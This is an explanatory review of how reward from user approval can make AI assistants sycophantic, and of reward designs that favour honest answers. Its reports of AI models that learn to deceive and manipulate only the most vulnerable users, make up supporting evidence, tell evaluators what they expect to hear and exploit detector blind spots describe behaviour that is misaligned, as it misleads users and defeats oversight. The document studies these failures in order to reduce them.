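Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro applied similar reasoning to the news in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). Readers who are unsure of a newspaper's quality think more highly of it when its reports fit what they already believe, so a newspaper that wants a good reputation has a reason to slant its reports toward those beliefs. The slant is smaller when readers are more likely to learn the truth from another source.

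### What checking changes

The same should hold for an assistant if users check its answers before they judge them. Suppose mistaken users who don't check approve of 80% of agreements and 40% of corrections, while those who do check approve of 10% and 90%. These numbers are invented. If users check a share v of the answers,

p_S = 0.8 − 0.7v

p_H = 0.4 + 0.5v

Users approve of corrections more often than they approve of agreement when v is above one third. The one-parameter agent is sure to become honest only when p_S is also below one half, which requires v to be above 0.43.

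| Share of answers checked | p_S | p_H | Agent with correct beliefs | One-parameter agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.45 | agrees | agrees |
| 30% | 0.59 | 0.55 | agrees | may settle on either |
| 40% | 0.52 | 0.60 | corrects | may settle on either |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.65 | corrects | corrects |

This assumes that users check both answers equally often, which seems unlikely. Users who are told they are right have little reason to check, whereas those who are corrected may look the answer up. If they check half of all corrections but only 10% of agreements, p_H is 0.65 and p_S is 0.73, so users still approve of agreement more often.

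For the one-parameter agent to be certain to become honest, users would have to check more than 43% of agreements but only 20% of corrections. Encouraging users to verify surprising answers would therefore help less than one might hope, because the most important checks are of agreements, which don't surprise them. A check also has to come before the rating, so a user who clicks thumbs-up immediately and discovers the mistake a week later counts as one who didn't check.

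*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) describes how some people check a chatbot's answers, based on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users compared its answers with those of other chatbots or with books. Others gave it business ideas they knew to be bad, or noticed that it reversed itself when they rephrased a question. The researchers searched for posts about flattery and agreeableness, so the sample can't show how common such checks are. The novices in Bo and colleagues' experiment could see their own models perform badly, but most still didn't suspect the chatbot.

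### Mixing questions on which users are right and wrong

So far p_S and p_H have referred only to mistaken users, but a log of user ratings also includes users who were right. Suppose users are right about 80% of the claims they make and approve of agreement 90% of the time when they are right. When they are wrong, they approve of 30% of agreements and 70% of corrections. Learning only from the exchanges where users are wrong would guarantee that the agent becomes honest. The table compares an assistant that agrees with everyone and one that always tells the truth.

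| Assistant | Approval when users are right | Approval when users are wrong | Approval overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| Always tells the truth | 90% | 70% | 86% |

Telling the truth still gets more approval than agreeing with everyone, but users now approve of both far more than half the time. An agent that pools all its exchanges and treats the two policies as opposites can settle on either. It will keep agreeing with everyone if it starts by doing so more than about 56% of the time.

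Even if users rejected every mistaken agreement, the condition for guaranteed honesty couldn't hold for all the questions together, because constant agreement would still earn 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. With the approval rates in the table, the condition could hold only if users were wrong about more than two thirds of their claims.

An agent that keeps a separate estimate for each policy is also hampered, though less. Honesty's advantage is 40 percentage points among mistaken users but 8 overall, because the two assistants behave identically in four out of five exchanges. The gap reaches two standard errors after about 11 answers of each kind from mistaken users, but takes about 180 of each from the mixed log.

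The agent in the two-answer setting is assumed to know when the user is wrong, so it could treat those exchanges differently from ones where the user is right. Training may not teach a real model to do this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* warns that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreeing with users is rewarded in general.

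### Telling users apart

An agent might also learn that different users approve of different answers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded this behavior. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

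Average approval rates can hide a group of users who prefer agreement. Suppose 2% of mistaken users approve of 90% of agreements and 10% of corrections, while the rest approve of 30% of agreements and 70% of corrections. Across all mistaken users, the approval rate is 0.31 for agreement (p_S) and 0.69 for correction (p_H), so an agent that treats them all alike corrects them all. An agent that can recognise the 2% agrees with them and corrects the rest, which raises its average approval from 68.8% to 70.4%.

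Being dishonest with only the vulnerable 2% of users would raise the overall approval rate slightly and leave little evidence. The assistant would be completely honest with the other 98%, and a developer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

The simulated users were vulnerable by design, so the experiment shows what training can do when users are vulnerable, but not how common such users are. Real users' prompts give a model some clues about how open they are to disagreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the preference for agreeable answers was stronger in exchanges where the user showed little openness.

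Assistants increasingly have information beyond the prompt. When the same researchers placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models. A conversation with a different person also raised it, while a long neutral text lowered it slightly. This suggests that the models were partly responding to personal context in general, rather than to what this user would like. The models also received no approval during the test, so the result isn't a direct example of the targeting that Williams and Carroll produced. OpenAI saw memory of past chats sometimes worsen sycophancy in its own product, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

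Distinguishing between users can also protect honesty. Suppose 60% of mistaken users approve of 80% of agreements and 20% of corrections, and the other 40% do the reverse. The overall approval rates are then 0.56 for agreement (p_S) and 0.44 for correction (p_H), so an agent that treats these users all alike agrees with everyone. An agent that distinguishes the two groups corrects the 40% who prefer correction, but it still agrees with the other 60%, who need correction most.

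### Users who know about the bias

The rational user in the earlier example considered that the adviser might be guessing, but not that it might be flattering her. Suppose she still thinks it has a 50% chance of being perfect, but now believes that if it isn't, it agrees with everybody. A perfect adviser agrees with her 80% of the time and a flatterer always does, so agreement lowers her estimate of that chance from 50% to 44%. A correction raises it to 100%, because a flatterer never corrects anyone.

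She might instead think that some unreliable advisers guess and others flatter. If she is 80% confident in her claim, a correction improves her opinion of the adviser when she thinks more than 60% of the unreliable ones are flatterers. If she thinks exactly 60% are, a correction cuts her confidence in the claim to 40%, so she now sides with the adviser. A user who knows that assistants tend to agree should therefore find their corrections more convincing, which would raise p_H and lower p_S.

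That calculation concerns one answer, and a long conversation may go differently. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated 100-round conversations between a chatbot and a perfectly rational user who starts out undecided between a true and a false hypothesis. In each round, the user states an opinion and the chatbot reports one of two pieces of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it truthfully, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated, even if it has to make the evidence up.

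The researchers counted how often the user ever became at least 99% certain of the false hypothesis. A user who assumed the chatbot was impartial almost never did when that was true, but did in half of conversations when the chatbot was always sycophantic. The researchers then simulated an informed user, who knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its evidence and gradually works out how often the chatbot chooses it that way.

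Informed users went wrong much less often than uninformed users. But when between 10% and 50% of a chatbot's answers were sycophantic, they still went wrong significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery became obvious and they stopped trusting the chatbot. A chatbot that could only select among true facts misled informed users more than one that could make facts up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

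Chandra and colleagues modelled users' beliefs, not their approval. But if people approve of answers they find convincing, the model's results suggest that warnings about sycophancy would reduce approval most for a crudely flattering chatbot. A chatbot that agreed only some of the time, and used only accurate facts when it did, could keep much of its approval even among users who had read about sycophancy.

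A sceptical audience can also limit how much an agent gains from deception. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026), a report on work in progress, considers a support chatbot whose developer wants users to keep talking. The chatbot tells everyone who needs support that they need it, and it can tell some people who are fine the same thing. But if it does this too often, users stop believing it.

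In their formula, if 30% of users need support and users carry on only when they are at least 50% sure they need it, the chatbot can mislead up to 43% of those who don't. If users demand 70% certainty, the limit drops to 18%. An independent sense of how they are doing also lowers the 43% limit, to 29% if that sense is right 60% of the time and the chatbot has to convince even those who feel fine. As with checking, outside information protects users even when it isn't very accurate.

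Some users don't want the truth, though all of these models assume that they do. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy became more sceptical, while others considered it acceptable or even desirable. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often looked for affirmation on purpose. Their high p_S does not come from a mistake about the adviser, so checking and warnings would be unlikely to lower it much.

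## Changing the reward so that honest answers earn more

Some users will keep approving of answers that agree with them, no matter how much they know about flattery. A developer can still change how their approval is turned into reward. This changes which answer earns more, while forced exploration and restricted beliefs change only what an agent tries or can believe.

### The smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing

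The most direct change is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the assistant agrees with a mistaken user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that keeps training from making a model more sycophantic.

Training against a reward model multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight e^(βr), and m_S and m_H are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. If the starting model agrees in a share q₀ of its answers, then

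odds of agreement after training = q₀/(1 − q₀) · m_S/m_H

Subtracting a penalty λ from the score of every agreeing answer shrinks its weight, and so the odds of agreement, by a factor of e^(−βλ). The odds stay where they started if e^(βλ) = m_S/m_H, which gives

λ* = (1/β)·log(m_S/m_H)

If m_S is no larger than m_H, training doesn't increase agreement and the penalty is zero. This is the formula in Theorem 6. With only two answers, the weights are e^(βr_S) and e^(βr_H), so β drops out and the penalty equals the difference in reward:

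λ* = r_S − r_H = log(w/(1 − w))

If agreement wins 60% of comparisons, the penalty is 0.41. It cancels the raters' preference exactly, so training leaves the model as it was.

When there are many possible answers, training with a uniform penalty on agreement still changes the model, because it can favour some corrections over others. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the policy trained with this penalty is closest to the result of ordinary training. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which splits into a part for the total share of agreement and a part for the mix of answers within each group, agreeing answers and corrections. The penalty keeps the mix that ordinary training would produce within each group and lowers the share of agreement only as far as the limit requires.

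The right penalty can depend heavily on β. In the earlier case of a few excellent agreements, no penalty is needed at β = 1, but 0.53 is needed at β = 2 and 1.00 at β = 3, so a developer can't rely on a trial run at low β to set the penalty.

The guarantee is also modest, since a model that agrees with 20% of mistaken users before training still agrees with 20% afterwards. If agreement wins 60% of comparisons and β = 5, a penalty of 0.41 keeps the rate at 20%, while lowering it to 1% takes a penalty of about 1.05.

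Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds agreement constant on average. That average can hide large differences between prompts. In the earlier mixed set, agreement won 60% of comparisons on 35% of the prompts and 40% of comparisons on the rest. At β = 10, a single penalty of 0.24 keeps overall agreement at 20%, but agreement rises to 57% on the first group of prompts and almost disappears on the others.

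Where users judge one answer at a time, a trainer could get a similar effect by overruling some of their approvals of agreement. The invented users approve of 70% of agreements and 60% of corrections. An agent with correct beliefs becomes honest once the trainer overrules more than one in seven of the approvals of agreement. The one-parameter agent is sure to become honest only if the trainer overrules more than two in seven, which brings p_S, the approval rate for agreement, below one half. If these users approved of only 40% of corrections, no penalty on agreement could guarantee honesty for the one-parameter agent, because p_H, the approval rate for corrections, would still be below one half. Even if the trainer overruled every approval of agreement, an agent that kept its whole record would agree about one time in six.

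### Knowing that the user is wrong

A penalty for agreeing with mistaken users requires judging both whether the answer agrees with the user and whether the user is mistaken. Without the second judgment, training would also discourage agreement with users who are right.

When a user is simulated, developers know whether the user is mistaken and can set the reward accordingly. Ranaldi and Pucci (2026), in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, trained models with a simulated user who sometimes gave a misleading hint. The model could ask for clarification, agree with the user or counter the user. Its reward fell if it agreed with a misleading hint or countered a user who hadn't given one. The model wasn't told which case applied. In real use, a second policy has to infer from the user's message how strongly to resist. They report less sycophancy across three models and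 11 languages.

Agreement is also hard to detect, because an assistant can endorse a false belief through what it leaves out or how it frames the facts. Shapira and colleagues warn that training may exploit a detector's systematic errors. Suppose the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten, always a softly worded one. If agreement starts at 20%, with a 60% win rate and a penalty of 0.41, it rises to 29% at β = 5 and to more than 60% at β = 10, where most answers are soft endorsements that escape the penalty.

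Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman, who subtracted an agreement signal from a reward model's scores and found less sycophancy when they used the adjusted scores to pick the best of several answers. That result supports such penalties, but it doesn't show whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

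### Raters who did not write the prompt

A penalty corrects the reward after raters have biased it. Having someone other than the prompt's writer judge the answers might reduce the bias itself, because a separate rater may not share the writer's mistaken beliefs. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, because people who are mistaken tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs.

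Suppose raters who share a misconception prefer agreement 80% of the time, and other raters prefer it 40% of the time. If the mistaken author rates the answers, agreement wins 80% of comparisons. If independent raters do and 10% of them share the misconception, agreement wins only 44%. But if 40% of them share it, agreement wins 56%, and training still increases sycophancy. Independent raters would therefore help most with rare misconceptions.

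Nobody has tested the conjecture directly, and the available comparisons only partly support it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* reports results from Chatbot Arena, whose voters wrote the prompts, and HH-RLHF, whose crowdworkers only played the user. When much was at stake for the user, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 16.3 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 2.9 in HH-RLHF. On contested factual claims, however, the margin was slightly larger in HH-RLHF, at 9.8 points compared with 7.8 in Chatbot Arena. A cleaner test would ask a prompt's author and a stranger to judge the same pair of answers.

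Replacing human judges with a language model may not remove the bias either. The same researchers picked 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small Llama model on the scores of a judge instructed to either emphasise or suppress each value. After 1,000 steps, emphasising the values had raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. Values picked at random had effects in both directions, so the judge's instructions matter as well as the choice to automate it.

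### Rewarding verified truth

A trainer who can check the answers doesn't need user approval and can instead give a reward of 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. An agent that is 70% sure the earth is round expects a reward of 0.7 for answering "round" and 0.3 for answering "flat", so it does best by giving the answer it considers more likely.

With a checker in the two-answer setting, p_H is the chance that the checker accepts a true answer, and p_S is the chance that it accepts a false one. A perfect checker has p_H = 1 and p_S = 0, which is the top-left corner of the square. Honesty is then the only equilibrium for an agent with correct beliefs and for the one-parameter agent. An imperfect checker moves the point away from that corner.

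Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) studied random errors of this kind under group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in *Rate or Fate?*. GRPO, a common training method, samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In their model, the share of false answers shrinks when p_H is above p_S and grows when p_H is below p_S. Errors that leave p_H above p_S only slow the learning. If the checker errs 10% of the time in each direction, their equation implies that false answers take about six times as long to fall from half of all answers to one in a thousand as they would with an error-free checker.

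In a test of this prediction, a small Qwen model learned to write Python code from corrupted rewards. Its accuracy on new problems rose when the checker accepted correct programs more often than incorrect ones, and fell when the checker accepted incorrect programs more often.

The one-parameter agent tolerates less noise than GRPO because it needs both of the checker's error rates to be below one half. With a checker that accepts 90% of true answers and 60% of false ones, GRPO would still learn to give true answers in this model, but the one-parameter agent could learn to give false ones.

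Predictable errors are worse than random ones. If a checker is wrong on 5% of questions because of a few misconceptions that the agent can recognise, always telling the truth earns 0.95 on average, while telling the checker what the checker believes earns 1. On the affected questions, p_S is 1 and p_H is 0, however good the checker's overall record is. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that if an evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, an agent that maximises its reward in every situation must be dishonest. They call such an agent an evaluation simulator because it answers as the evaluator would.

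### Questions that nobody can check

A trainer could avoid this problem by rewarding only answers that a reliable person or program has checked. The problem would remain for other questions, including those on which the assistant knows more than its developers.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of an engineer who labels code as correct or incorrect. If every label in training is right, an agent that reports whether the code is correct earns full reward, and so does an agent that predicts what the engineer would say. The two behave identically until they meet code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find. The first agent then reports the fault, while the second calls the code correct.

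Their impossibility theorem shows that perfect feedback during training can't rule out the second agent if the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere and the training method has no bias toward any of the agents that do equally well in training. The theorem establishes that dishonesty is possible, but not how likely it is. It also doesn't rule out solutions that examine an agent's internal workings, since these could distinguish agents that behave alike.

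Better instruments can make some hidden facts checkable. Astronomers had only inferred Neptune's existence until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Advice and contested opinions are harder to check, because a better instrument may not show which answer is right.

### Rewarding answers that are more common than predicted

The Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS), which Dražen Prelec proposed for surveys in 2004, works without anyone knowing the correct answers. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The score favours answers that are more common than the group predicted.

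In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Serhii Mytsyk, Yiming Zhang and Vikram Krishnamurthy used this score as a reward for a language model. The model answered the same question 64 times, attaching a prediction to each answer, and each answer counted as a separate respondent. GRPO already samples groups of answers in this way, and the method needed no human judgments or answer key.

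If response i gives answer k, its score is

log(x_k/ȳ_k) + Σ_j x_j·log(y_ij/x_j)

Here x_j is the share of the group that gives answer j, y_ij is the prediction of that share in response i, and ȳ_j is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first term, the information score, is positive if the answer is more common than predicted. The second, the prediction score, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

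Suppose a user who thinks the earth is flat gets four responses. Three are "round", each with a prediction that 60% of the group will be "round". The fourth is "flat", with a prediction of 40% for "round". The geometric mean of the predictions is (0.6³ × 0.4)^(1/4) = 0.542 for "round" and (0.4³ × 0.6)^(1/4) = 0.443 for "flat". The information score is log(0.75/0.542) for "round" and log(0.25/0.443) for "flat".

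| Answer | Responses | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round | 3 | +0.32 | −0.05 | +0.27 |
| Flat | 1 | −0.57 | −0.25 | −0.82 |

The four totals add up to zero, as they always do under this formula. GRPO makes "round" more likely and "flat" less likely, although the earth's actual shape is not an input to the calculation.

The result depends on the predictions. If all four responses had predicted that 85% of answers would be "round", that answer would have been less common than predicted. Each response that said "round" would then score −0.16, and the one that said "flat" would score +0.48.

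### Why honest answers should score higher

The method works if honest answers are usually more common than the group predicts. Suppose that a model under no pressure would answer "true" 80% of the time on half of the questions and 20% of the time on the other half. When the model writes a single response, it can't tell which kind of question it has, but the conclusion it reaches is evidence. If it concludes "true", it should predict that 68% of the group's answers will be "true" (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If it concludes "false", it should predict 32%.

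In a large, honest group on the first kind of question, 80% say "true", but the geometric mean of the predictions is 58% because the minority expected "true" to be rare. This makes "true" surprisingly common. A response that concludes "true" is produced without information about whether it is in the majority, but its information score averages 0.13 if it says "true" and −0.43 if it says "false". A response that always repeats the user's view, which matches its own conclusion half the time, averages −0.15. The prediction score averages −0.13 in every case, so the total averages 0 for honesty and −0.28 for sycophancy.

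Mytsyk and colleagues prove that sycophantic answers earn less on average in sufficiently large groups. This holds for one sycophantic response among honest ones, and also if every response has the same chance, strictly between 0 and 1, of following the user. The theorem makes three assumptions about the model:

- Its responses act like respondents who draw private conclusions independently from the same underlying belief, share expectations about that belief, and rule out no answer entirely.
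- Each conclusion is informative about the others, so different conclusions lead to different beliefs about the group.
- A sycophantic response changes its answer to fit the user but still makes the best available prediction.

Honesty earns more on average across questions, but not in every case. The researchers give an example in which 90% of the model's honest answers support the user but the predictions are close to 50%. Always agreeing then earns a higher information score than honesty, 0.59 compared with 0.37. The researchers consider such cases fairly harmless because the model already tends to believe what the user says.

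The theorem ranks average rewards but doesn't prove that training will reduce sycophancy. It also doesn't specify how large the group must be, so the researchers treated 64 as an approximation.

### Other outcomes of the same reward

An answer's score here depends on the other answers, so learning resembles a game among copies of the same model. Honest reporting is an equilibrium of this game in large groups, but other outcomes can also last.

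Mytsyk and colleagues prove that a group can't raise its information score by agreeing on an answering rule other than honesty. The scores would be the same, however, if every response reported the opposite of its conclusion and adjusted its prediction to match. The researchers expect training to stay near honesty because an instruction-tuned model starts there, and any mixture of honest and reversed answers earns less than either alone.

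Training can also make a group of responses unanimous, because an answer that is becoming more common scores well as long as the predictions underestimate how common it is. Once every response gives the user's answer and confidently predicts that the others will too, every score is zero and GRPO has no differences to learn from. The model then keeps giving that answer, much as an agent that never corrects anyone gets no evidence about corrections.

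The reward also can't correct a false belief. If most of the model's own reasoning led to the conclusion that the earth was flat, "flat" would usually be the surprisingly common answer, and training would reinforce the honest report of a false belief.

### Results of training with the Bayesian Truth Serum

Mytsyk and colleagues wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with an opinion from a user, and kept 100 for the final test. They asked each test question with and without the opinion and counted how often the model's answer changed. After training, SmolLM3-3B changed its answer on 4% of questions, down from 23%. Its accuracy with the opinion rose from 80% to 93%, while its accuracy without it fell by two percentage points.

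Variants of the reward did very differently. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Reward | Change in answer flips | Change in accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Full BTS score | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Correct answers, using labels | −18 | +17 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust BTS | +11 | −13 |
| Randomised Robust BTS | 0 | −5 |

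The theory predicts that using the information score alone will fail, because nothing then keeps the predictions accurate. By the end of the run that used only this score, the model gave the same answer to nearly every prompt that asked for a prediction.

The prediction score alone also worked, perhaps because of the prompt wording mentioned earlier, or because majority responses tend to include better predictions. In the flat-earth group, that score alone would have favoured the three "round" responses.

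The last three rows use related scoring rules. Peer Truth Serum rewards a response for matching another one, and rewards it more if that answer has been rare in the past. Robust BTS has the stronger theoretical guarantee, since honesty is a strict equilibrium in any group of at least three. That guarantee did not predict the result of training, which made sycophancy worse. The researchers conjecture that the extra reward for rare answers is what matters. They also point out that each Robust BTS score depends on only two other responses, so the reward may have been too noisy.

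The baselines were three existing methods that use correct answers. Training on synthetic examples reduced flips to 1%, and adjusting only selected parts of the network reduced them to 3%. SMART, which trains on reasoning paths found by search, left them at 17%. With only 100 test questions, the differences between 1%, 3% and 4% are too small to rank the methods. The first two baselines needed about one eightieth of the computing power, so BTS makes sense mainly where nobody has the correct answers.

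The effect also varied between models. On the same test, flips fell by nine points for Phi-3 but rose by one to three points for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, though these increases were small enough to be chance. Qwen had less room to improve because it started at 10%. Phi-3 eventually gave the same answer whether or not the user gave an opinion, but its accuracy dropped, so the researchers used the correct answers to pick an earlier version by hand. In a separate test with repeated pushback, all five models held their positions for longer, three of them significantly longer. The researchers ran each experiment only once.

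Rewards of this general type have some independent support. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) reports training an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward based on how well answers help predict one another. The model recovered most of the truthfulness it had lost in deliberately harmful fine-tuning, even when a model about sixty times smaller calculated the reward.

### How the three rewards compare

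| | Penalty on agreement | Verified truth | Bayesian Truth Serum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the trainer must know | Whether the user is wrong and whether the answer agrees | The correct answer | Neither, but each question needs many answers with predictions |
| What the theory guarantees | No more agreement than in the starting model | Honesty is optimal if the checker is always right | Honest answers earn more on average in large groups |
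| Is honesty the only stable outcome? | No, some agreement usually remains | Yes on checked questions, for a learner that tries both answers, if the checker accepts truth more often than falsehood | No, reversed or unanimous answers can also persist |
| Main weakness | Agreement that the detector misses | Predictable errors and questions nobody can check | Inaccurate predictions and false beliefs in the model |

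A developer could combine rewards and penalties, for example by rewarding verified truth on factual questions and penalising agreement with a user's mistake on other questions. Someone would still have to recognise the mistake, which is hardest on the questions where answers aren't verified.

### What developers report

Developers sometimes publish sycophancy results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. It qualified the claim by mentioning "wet blanket" responses, a phrase that suggests an assistant too ready to discourage people. The comparison covers whole models, so it can't show which training change was responsible.

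A reward that discourages agreement should also discourage needless disagreement, because an assistant that objected to everything would score perfectly on a test that contained only mistaken users. The grader in *From Preference Data to Personalization* therefore counts a strong challenge to a valid claim as a separate error, and Ranaldi and Pucci penalize needless disagreement in the reward.
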